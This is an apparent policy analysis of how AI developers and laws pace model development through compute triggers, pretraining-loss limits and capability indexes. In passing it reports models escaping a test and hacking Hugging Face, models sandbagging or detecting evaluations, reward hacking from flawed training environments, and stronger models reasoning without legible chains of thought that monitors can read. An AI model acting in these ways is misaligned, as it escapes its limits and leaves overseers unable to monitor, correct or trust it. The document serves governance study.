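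The same reduction in loss can represent very different amounts of progress. As a model approaches the floor, the lowest loss it can reach, each further reduction takes more effective compute, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low that floor is. This uncertainty is one of four problems with the measure that *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists from OpenAI's post. Suppose the reducible loss again falls with an exponent of 0.093. Lowering the loss from 0.73 to 0.70 then takes about 2.2× the effective compute if the floor is 0.30, and about 17× if it is 0.60.

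Equal steps in effective compute are no safer as a guide. For simplicity, this example assumes that each planned scaling step in effective compute halves the error rate on each step of the 50-step task. A company tests its current model, which is 90 percent reliable on each step of the task, on the whole task 20 times. There is a 90 percent chance that every attempt fails. After one planned scaling step, the next model succeeds 7.7 percent of the time and has an 80 percent chance of at least one success in the same test, so the company would probably learn that the ability was coming while it was still unreliable. If an algorithmic breakthrough makes that scaling step as large as three, the company goes from a model that appeared unable to do the task to one that does it 53 percent of the time.

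The same gain in prediction that makes a model more capable can also make it harder to monitor. 日本時事新聞 describes OpenAI research from November 2026 which found that models with lower loss can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it shouldn't.

Danger can also rise without any drop in the base model's loss. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough that post-training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher.

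OpenAI may not need an unusual jump to reach the next level Pachocki describes. Its best internal model has a loss 0.032 above the top of the 0.68–0.70 range, which is a smaller gap than the 0.045 drop between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

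## Testing triggers and legal thresholds based on compute

Thorough safety tests take time, so a company has to decide how much a model may change before it must test again. The condition that requires testing is called a testing trigger. Companies first set their triggers as multiples of effective compute, while legislators set thresholds in raw training compute. Both approaches work well when a much more capable model takes much more compute to train. When most of the improvement comes from a better method, a trigger in effective compute works only if someone measures the gain, and a threshold in raw compute doesn't account for it at all.

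### How companies first defined a step

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three gave a number:

| Company | Increase in effective compute that called for tests | Other reasons to test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4×, even in the middle of a training run | Every three months |
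| OpenAI | 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind | 6× (as an aim) | Every three months of progress in fine-tuning |

Because the companies based their testing triggers on effective compute, a more efficient method was supposed to make the next test happen sooner. The three-month limits covered improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as further training and better tools.

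Anthropic combined its trigger with a safety buffer, intending its tests to give a warning while a model was still a 6× increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level. If the next model uses 4× as much effective compute, the tests give a warning while it is still a 1.5× increase away from the dangerous level. If it uses 10× as much, it is already 1.7× past the dangerous level when Anthropic first tests it.

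The buffer proved hard to establish. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to show a 6× margin. It had relied on rough predictions because no available technique could give confident ones. The company thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is reasonable for small steps, but the buffer matters when a step produces a large jump.

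The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's answers, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model to be low. But in the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning alone improved results on many benchmarks as much as using over 9× more training compute would, which is more than the whole buffer.

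Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. From October 2024, a model needed a full assessment if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to a 4× increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

### A doubling of compute with a fivefold gain

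In an earlier example, a company doubled its compute and adopted a method 5× as efficient, so its effective compute grew 10×. A testing trigger set at a 4× increase in raw compute would not go off, because raw compute only doubled.

A 4× trigger counted in effective compute goes off only if the company estimates the gain at 2× or more. If it knows the true gain in advance, it also knows that a test is due well before the run ends. Call the last tested model's compute one unit, so that the new run takes two. With a 5× gain, the new model passes 4× after 0.8 units, or 40 percent of the run. The same calculation for the other companies' original multiples gives:

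| Trigger in effective compute | Smallest estimated gain that sets it off by the end of the run | Point in the run when a known 5× gain sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1× | 20% |
| 4× | 2× | 40% |
| 6× | 3× | 60% |

If the company discovers the gain only when it tests the finished model, it has already passed the 4× rule's testing point by a factor of 2.5.

Even a careful company can underestimate an algorithmic gain that grows with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a gain of 1.1× in small runs becomes 4× in large ones. A planned doubling of compute would then be equivalent to an 8× increase, not the 2.2× the company expected. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. These measurements would help if companies made them near full scale, but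 another small trial would give 1.1× again.

The company can also estimate the gain during the run by comparing the model's loss with what the old method would have reached. Early estimates tend to be too low because much of the improvement appears towards the end of training, when developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. An unfinished model therefore looks worse than a finished one trained with the same compute. The company could correct for this using records of its earlier runs, if the new method's loss falls in the same pattern.

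Reinforcement learning for reasoning is even harder for such a trigger to catch. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only about 1.2× the total training compute of its base model, V3, and this kind of training barely changes pretraining loss. A 4× trigger would have missed it whether the company counted operations or inferred effective compute from loss. A six-month limit might not have caught it in time either, since DeepSeek presented R1-Zero a month after releasing V3.

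Inferring effective compute from the finished model's abilities solves this problem, but the company then has to test the model to find out whether a further assessment is required. Anthropic's 2024 rule used automated tests that needed few resources to decide whether a more resource-intensive assessment was due. This works for abilities the automated tests cover.

Of the three rules, only OpenAI's original one listed a major algorithmic breakthrough as a separate reason to test. In the example, researchers who recognised the new method as a breakthrough would have had to test the model even if they had badly underestimated the gain. But the Transformer looked like a modest improvement in small experiments, and a company could easily fail to recognise the next such advance before a large run.

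### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of the company's earlier policy, took effect on 24 February. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any model it releases that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or through automated research.

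"Significantly" is not defined as a multiple in either case. Effective compute appears only in a footnote about a different threshold, for AI that automates research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if overall AI capability starts to progress twice as fast and automation is a plausible main cause. The footnote's example is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3×, for an "effective scaleup" of 9×. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a scaleup of 81×.

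METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before would fall just short of this. In the footnote's terms, it comes to about 65× a year. Because of the second condition, the automation threshold would not be met if human researchers on their own found a method that doubled the pace of progress, however large the jump. The company would then have to rely on its judgement that the resulting model was significantly more capable.

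Anthropic says it made the change partly because it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. In February 2026, for example, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automation threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In the same rewrite, Anthropic stopped promising to meet its strictest safety recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks pausing alone could let the least careful companies set the pace.

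OpenAI dropped its 2× rule in April 2025. Its revised framework covered any deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards did not address. Examples included agents used only inside the company that substantially advanced the state of the art, and small updates or distilled models that turned out unexpectedly capable. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its 6× aim with regular tests of its most powerful models and of any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. In September 2025, it added a risk assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model, and another when a later version had meaningful new capabilities.

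These rules suit the way companies now build models better than the old rules did. A reasoning model like o1 would clearly count as more capable, whatever its pretraining loss. But the company must notice the change and decide whether it is significant, often while competitors are releasing their own models. Under the old rules, anyone who knew the dates could tell that Anthropic's tests were three days late, but it would be much harder to show that a company had wrongly judged a model to be only slightly more capable than the last.

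### Legal thresholds in Europe and the United States

The laws use raw compute. They set a fixed level for each model, not a permitted increase over the last one.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

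California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report at release and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares these two laws with a third in Illinois, which also concerns transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

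#### How the laws count later training

The European count includes pretraining, the generation of synthetic training data, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before release. California's includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A base model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train would therefore cross California's threshold if reinforcement learning added another 2 × 10^25.

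Every operation counts equally toward a compute threshold, however much it improves the model. The reasoning training behind o1 improved the model more than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but it would probably add less than 10 percent to the total compute counted under a legal threshold.

A 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes other compute that may go uncounted. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, regulators typically count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one. They also leave out the compute used to build reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI researchers credited such graders for much of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute, about 25 percent of the pretraining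 budget for Microsoft's phi-4. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the European threshold if its developer used another 25 percent to generate synthetic data.

New York's legislature tried to close the gap for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The European Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth. An outside company could therefore have made a jump as large as R1-Zero's from a published base model and stayed below the threshold.

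#### The same step under the two kinds of law

How much a jump matters under a fixed threshold depends on where the company starts. Suppose its last tested model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the next takes 4 × 10^25, again with a 5× gain in efficiency. The second model has ten times the effective compute of the first, but both are above the European threshold and below the American ones. In Europe the developer already has to assess each model, even if the jump goes undetected. California's law covers neither model, so the tenfold step creates no new duty there.

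### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below 10^26

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how many leading models the American thresholds covered. On 4 December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less. The thresholds had therefore missed even some models that advanced the state of the art. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so Anthropic had not simply shifted compute to a stage it didn't count.

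In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold. If so, these laws still cover the largest training runs but miss many of the next largest.

Efficiency gains could soon move those larger models below the threshold as well. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods Anthropic developed afterwards are about 3× as efficient. The company could then train an equally capable and equally dangerous model with 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 imposes no duties on developers for models trained with that much compute or less.

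Anthropic had expected its models to outgrow the threshold. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by the blogger Willison, says Anthropic told him in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below the threshold, though they were far more capable.

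Kaplan thinks this could continue. 机器之心 reports that he expects a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because the company would need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the total compute used for one model would be a poor measure of that model's capability.

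#### The Hugging Face break-in

California's compute threshold had already left a gap in the state's AI safety law, SB 53, before the disclosure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

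A lower threshold might not have been enough. California's SB 53, as enacted, counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if there is evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model can break into another company's computers without clearly meeting either condition.

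The incident did change OpenAI's position. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state set out next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

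#### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish said publicly in December that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs, and that Anthropic considers the greater effect reasonable. The proposal deserves some credit because it would place more of Anthropic's own products under regulation, although Anthropic already has to follow the European rules at the same threshold.

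Lowering the threshold tenfold would bring many current models under the law, but better methods would gradually make the change less effective. If training becomes 3× as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. At 10× a year, that drop will take one year. SB 53 provides for an annual review of its definitions from 2027, so the state could keep lowering the threshold. Reviewers would need to keep up with methods that companies treat as secret, and a single large advance could make a new threshold outdated within months.

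McCandlish also warned that progress may speed up without training runs getting much larger, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. He therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a run.

Low training compute is also a problem for international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances while monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If leading models take less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which could still be well above 10^26.

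### The dispute over compute as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), predates these disclosures. It argues that compute is the most practical basis for deciding which models regulators should look at first. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it costs little to measure. It is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, unless a better method is available. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for closer scrutiny, and tests of those models would then determine what safeguards they need. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre takes a similar view.

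The timing of compute thresholds is their hardest advantage to replace. A regulator can learn about a planned training run months before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. A threshold used as a filter can also tolerate flagging some harmless models, because the developer loses some time and money on an assessment. Missing a dangerous model is far worse, because no assessment follows.

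In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for even this limited use. She points out that scaling laws predict pretraining loss but not which abilities a model will have, and that small models often overtake much larger ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within about a year. Their published sizes and training data imply that Llama 3 8B took roughly a fifth of the compute to train.

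Hooker prefers thresholds that move with the field, for example by covering the models in the top few percent for compute, combined with other indicators of risk. A moving threshold would avoid leaving an outdated number in place. But it would do little about an algorithmic breakthrough at one company, because that company's model could be the most capable in the world while using less compute than its rivals' models. Identifying such a model would depend on the other indicators.

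*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a related criticism of rules that rely on pretraining scale as a bottleneck. It cites evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. Pretraining loss fell sharply during 2026, which counts against the first claim. The concern about regulation has still held up, partly because most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP.

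The 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers takes a position between Hooker's and that of Heim and Koessler. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. The writers think that link has been weakening because reasoning training gives more ability per operation, much of the relevant compute goes uncounted, and tools can improve a finished model. They note that legislators could lower the threshold from time to time if better pretraining methods were the only change, but they doubt that this is enough when the whole process of building a model keeps changing.

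Even so, they thought compute could identify which models deserve scrutiny, since the most advanced abilities would probably keep appearing in the models that used the most compute. McCandlish's disclosure weakens that argument considerably for a threshold of 10^26, but much less for one of 10^25. A filter at 10^25 would catch more ordinary models, but it would also be more likely to catch efficient frontier models. I would hold the filter to a lower standard than Hooker does, because a regulator can correct a false alarm by testing the model.

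The article also suggests regulating organisations instead of individual models. Such a law would cover Anthropic no matter how far an efficiency breakthrough cut the number of operations needed to train a particular Claude model. Regulators would still need a way to decide when a model had changed enough to need new tests.

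## Limits based on pretraining loss or measured ability

A limit can apply to the results of a training run instead of the number of operations it uses. Pretraining loss and capabilities indexes both reflect improvements in method, even if nobody at the company has worked out how large those improvements are. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thought loss was a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

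Suppose the company that doubles its compute and adopts a method 5× as efficient had a loss of 0.76 on its last model. Suppose also that the lowest possible loss is 0.40 and the reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.093. The planned doubling would bring the loss down to about 0.74, while the actual tenfold step would bring it to 0.69. A limit of 0.72 would allow the planned step but stop the actual one. Developers measure loss throughout pretraining, so the company would find out before the run ended. It would reach 0.72 about a third of the way through, or somewhat later, since a partly trained model has a higher loss than a finished one trained with the same compute.

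### What Pachocki proposed

In November 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In the passage Davidmanheim reproduces, Pachocki proposes a first limit on development, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and a concrete advance that developers must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses these models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack the safety arguments made for them.

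机器之心 chose loss because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. It may also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. A company also knows the loss before it begins reinforcement learning, during which the model, unlike in pretraining, may run code and use tools. A company that discovers a jump after pretraining can therefore improve its monitoring and security before starting reinforcement learning.

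Pachocki adds that loss works as a measure no matter how much of the development AI has automated. If an AI system finds a better pretraining method overnight, the next model's loss should fall just as it would if a person had found it.

The proposal was an outline. Three OpenAI employees quickly said they were not making a specific proposal, and Larsen and colleagues point out that the outline does not specify who would judge whether a company has complied. The condition for crossing a limit may be the hardest part to write. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, the companies would have to accept a very long halt or settle for weaker evidence.

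#### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on pretraining loss prevents developers from using a better method to train a model stronger than the limit allows, but researchers can still look for better methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused discoveries could leak, be stolen, or let a company that broke the agreement catch up very quickly, so they would also restrict research on pretraining methods.

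Relaxing the limit in small steps would reduce the danger from companies that comply. Under the same assumptions as before, going from a limit of 0.72 to one of 0.70 takes about one doubling of effective compute. A company with enough stored improvements for a twentyfold step could take only one doubling before it had to stop again, whereas after a pause with a fixed end date it could use all of them at once. A thief or a company that left the agreement would still get the full twentyfold step.

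### Loss and the later stages of training

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to the summary of his argument in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The most striking mismatches come from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's more recent models look rather different in the figures that 机器之心 gives:

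| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking these seven models by pretraining loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by the index. The exception is the August internal model, which scored below Opus 5.5 on the index despite its lower pretraining loss. A loss limit of 0.240 would have blocked the August model but allowed Opus 5.5, which is more capable.

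Loss is a poorer guide to the size of each step. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002, which a company judging its steps by loss would have thought negligible, but the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the score rose by 4.8 points.

Pachocki anticipated this objection. Larsen and colleagues list advances outside pretraining among the four problems he names, and he planned to base his limits on other measurements as well. Larsen and colleagues reply that this gap makes a loss limit incomplete, but harmful only if it replaces something better. A loss limit could still slow progress considerably. If Ivanov's result for open-weight models also held for closed ones, which he doubts, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace. Kaplan's first objection therefore defeats a rule based on loss alone, but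 not one that combines loss with other measurements.

### Making a model look worse than it is

A company close to a limit has a reason to want a worse test result. Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can raise its pretraining loss while giving up almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished model and later training may make up the difference.

Some of his examples do not require the developer to be dishonest. A developer could change how it makes the last, small adjustments of pretraining in a way that raises the base model's loss but does not weaken the model after reinforcement learning. It could add other training goals alongside next-token prediction. Or it could leave the test text in a format that differs from the training data, so the model predicts it less well.

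Larsen and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which a company trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives zero probability to every token with that letter and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

Auditors would notice that at once, but a company wouldn't need to go so far. Cutting a model's probability for the correct token to a tenth of its value, on one token in a hundred, raises its average loss by 0.023, which is most of the 0.029 difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model.

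Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out ability the company had hidden. If this restored the missing probabilities, the original loss was misleading. They expect companies that cheat flagrantly to get caught, but admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would change the model's loss as a side effect.

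Kaplan thinks a capabilities index is harder to manipulate in this way, because a company would have to either make its product worse or misreport the result, and auditors can more easily detect a false report. But a company can also lower the score by giving the model less time to think or worse tools during the test, then selling it with better settings. Auditors would therefore have to check the test conditions as well as the answers. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability. This is much less of a concern when measuring a base model's average error on ordinary text. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, but that a company could easily game it by deliberately doing badly on a known set of text.

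### Whether a cap makes reinforcement learning more dangerous

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would change how companies build models. If they could not pretrain better base models, they would take smaller, cheaper ones and put them through much heavier reinforcement learning. They might even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where a limit on pretraining loss would not apply. (A rule could close that gap by covering next-token training whenever it takes place.)

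He argues that this would produce less safe models. In Anthropic's experience, stronger base models generalise better from training meant to make them behave well. But heavy reinforcement learning magnifies mistakes in the rewards. If one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments rewards a model for scoring well by the wrong means, the model may learn to chase scores elsewhere. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

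#### The misalignment scores

Kaplan also published results from an automated audit that scores models for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Anthropic had put four models through later training as part of the same generation. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

The scores fall at every step, by 16 percent overall, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have detected more often that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test would score better without being any safer, which would bias the comparison towards the pattern Anthropic found.

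The four scores also don't directly test Kaplan's prediction. The models differ in the strength of their base models, whereas his prediction is about what happens when a company compensates for a weaker base model with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic could test this by giving a small base model much more reinforcement learning, until it matched a larger one on the capabilities index, and then comparing their misalignment scores. Without such an experiment, the reports of flawed environments are more direct evidence for his concern than the four scores. A more capable model with a lower misalignment score also isn't necessarily less dangerous, because each remaining failure may do more harm.

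#### Reasoning that nobody can read

Pretraining carries its own risk, because stronger base models can do more work without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base-model loss correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. Design changes can add to the effect; a looped model, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, can do more calculation before it writes anything.

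Kaplan acknowledges the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text when asked to. Kaplan answers that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor. On balance, he thinks it is riskier to limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

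His answer works better for monitors that check a model's actions than for those that read its written plans. A stronger monitor should be better at recognising a harmful action, such as an attempt to copy passwords, but no monitor can read a plan that the model never wrote down. A loss limit would help preserve the kind of monitoring that Pachocki wants replaced before developers go further, and Kaplan gives little weight to that benefit in his objection.

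draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' loss relates to the length of task they can complete without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has already done. Developers could then limit that length directly. The limit would also apply to a looped or heavily trained model whose pretraining loss was unremarkable.

### Combining the measures

Four days before Kaplan's article appeared, Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan proposes using several measures together. He would keep loss as an early warning, add a capabilities index for the finished model, and test how well models can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. Outside evaluators and a waiting period after training would support these measures.

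Each measure becomes available at a different time. A company knows the loss during pretraining. It can test partly trained versions of a model on the index during reinforcement learning, although many companies would find it easier to wait for the finished model. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved over 10,400 training steps, so regular testing could have revealed much of its jump before training ended. Research speed takes longer to estimate because a company needs results from several models to tell a new trend from ordinary variation.

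Suppose a company makes one of three advances and its compute stays well below any legal threshold:

| Advance | Loss limit | Index limit | Tracking of AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better pretraining method | Catches it during the run | Catches it later, and may understate it | Gives early warning only if AI is already speeding up the search for methods |
| A gain like the first reasoning models | Misses it | Catches it if testers allow enough thinking time | Misses the first jump, but may show its effect on later research |
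| A wholly new way of building models | May not apply | Catches it only in abilities the benchmarks cover | Misses it if people find it without much help from AI |

OpenAI's progress in 2026 shows how a capability index can understate a pretraining gain. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast as before, but capability indexes showed no comparable change. A limit on index scores, set by extrapolating earlier scores, might have allowed the model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems.

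In the reasoning case, by contrast, GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, and only a test after reinforcement learning would have shown the 15.5-point gain. By then the company already has the more capable model, so an index limit can delay its use but can't give the advance notice that Pachocki values.

A wholly new method is the hardest case for any of these measures. For example, a text diffusion model starts with a scrambled or blank passage and improves all of it over several rounds. Because it doesn't predict one next token at a time, an ordinary loss limit has no obvious equivalent for it. An index still works, since anyone can mark the answers, but it becomes imprecise if the model is far above the level of the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's formula, with a slope of 0.1, going from 50 to 51 percent on a benchmark corresponds to a gain of 0.4 index points, and going from 98 to 99 percent corresponds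 to a gain of 7. At such high scores, one or two lucky answers could hide most of a jump or create the appearance of one.

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) proposes judging models by whether they complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated test environments. Such tests measure danger more directly than loss or a general ability index does, but they only cover dangers that someone has thought of, and a new method may bring others.

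Developers also have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. The most cautious rule would be to stop when any one of them crosses its limit. With suitable limits, this rule would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. An average would hide a large jump on one measure if results on the others were ordinary, which is the problem that led Kaplan to propose several measures. The cautious rule would also produce more false alarms, which companies would have to accept as part of the agreement.

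### Comparing one company with another

A common limit needs a common scale. Companies split text into tokens differently, but this is fairly easy to correct. A model's loss summed over all the tokens of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. Dividing that sum by the number of characters gives a figure that does not depend directly on the number of tokens:

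loss per character = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of characters)

Suppose one company's model splits a 1,000-character text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another company's model splits it into 400 tokens and has a loss of 0.50 per token. Both have a loss of 0.20 per character, although the second looks much better when loss is measured per token.

The correction is useful only if both models are tested on the same text. OpenAI uses its own codebase, and adjusting the units can't convert a result on that code into a result on Anthropic's text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. Companies would need to keep it out of their training data, but they would have less temptation than usual to cheat, because training on the test text would lower their loss and bring them closer to the limit. A company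 might instead remove similar text from its training data to keep its loss high, but if the shared dataset covered many useful subjects, this would sacrifice a lot of valuable training material.

Don't Worry About the Vase argues that companies should publish their figures without waiting for a shared scale, because the change between a company's successive models matters most at first. Each company could begin with a limit in its own units. This would help control the size of its steps, but competitors could not tell whether their limits were equally strict.

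Capabilities indexes score models on a common scale, but the models are not yet tested under the same conditions. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, three points below Fable 5.2. The two models ran with different kinds of settings, so their order might change in a fair comparison.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says companies have already promised under the White House Accords to set standards and best practices for safety, and he hopes that discussing loss will help. Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures. But by early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged proposals without agreeing on a measure or a limit. They could not yet have applied a shared limit to their strongest internal models, because those models had no result in common. Their losses were measured on different text, and Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's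 model.

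## Evaluation between training, internal use and release

Without an agreed limit, each company has to rely on its own checks to catch an unexpectedly strong model. A model goes through several stages before the public can use it. At each stage, the company can learn more about the model, but the model usually also gains more access to computers and people.

### Where a company could catch a jump

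Suppose again that a company doubles its compute and uses a method 5× as efficient, without knowing how much the method helps. It could discover that the combined step is tenfold at any of the stages below. The times are approximate. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model.

| Stage | What the company can measure | Time needed | Harm already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | Efficiency gain at small scale | Days to weeks | A leak of the method to rivals |
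| Checkpoints in pretraining | Loss, compared with a forecast | Almost none | Theft of a partly trained model |
| Checkpoints in reinforcement learning | Ability and behaviour on short tests | Days | Escape from a training environment |
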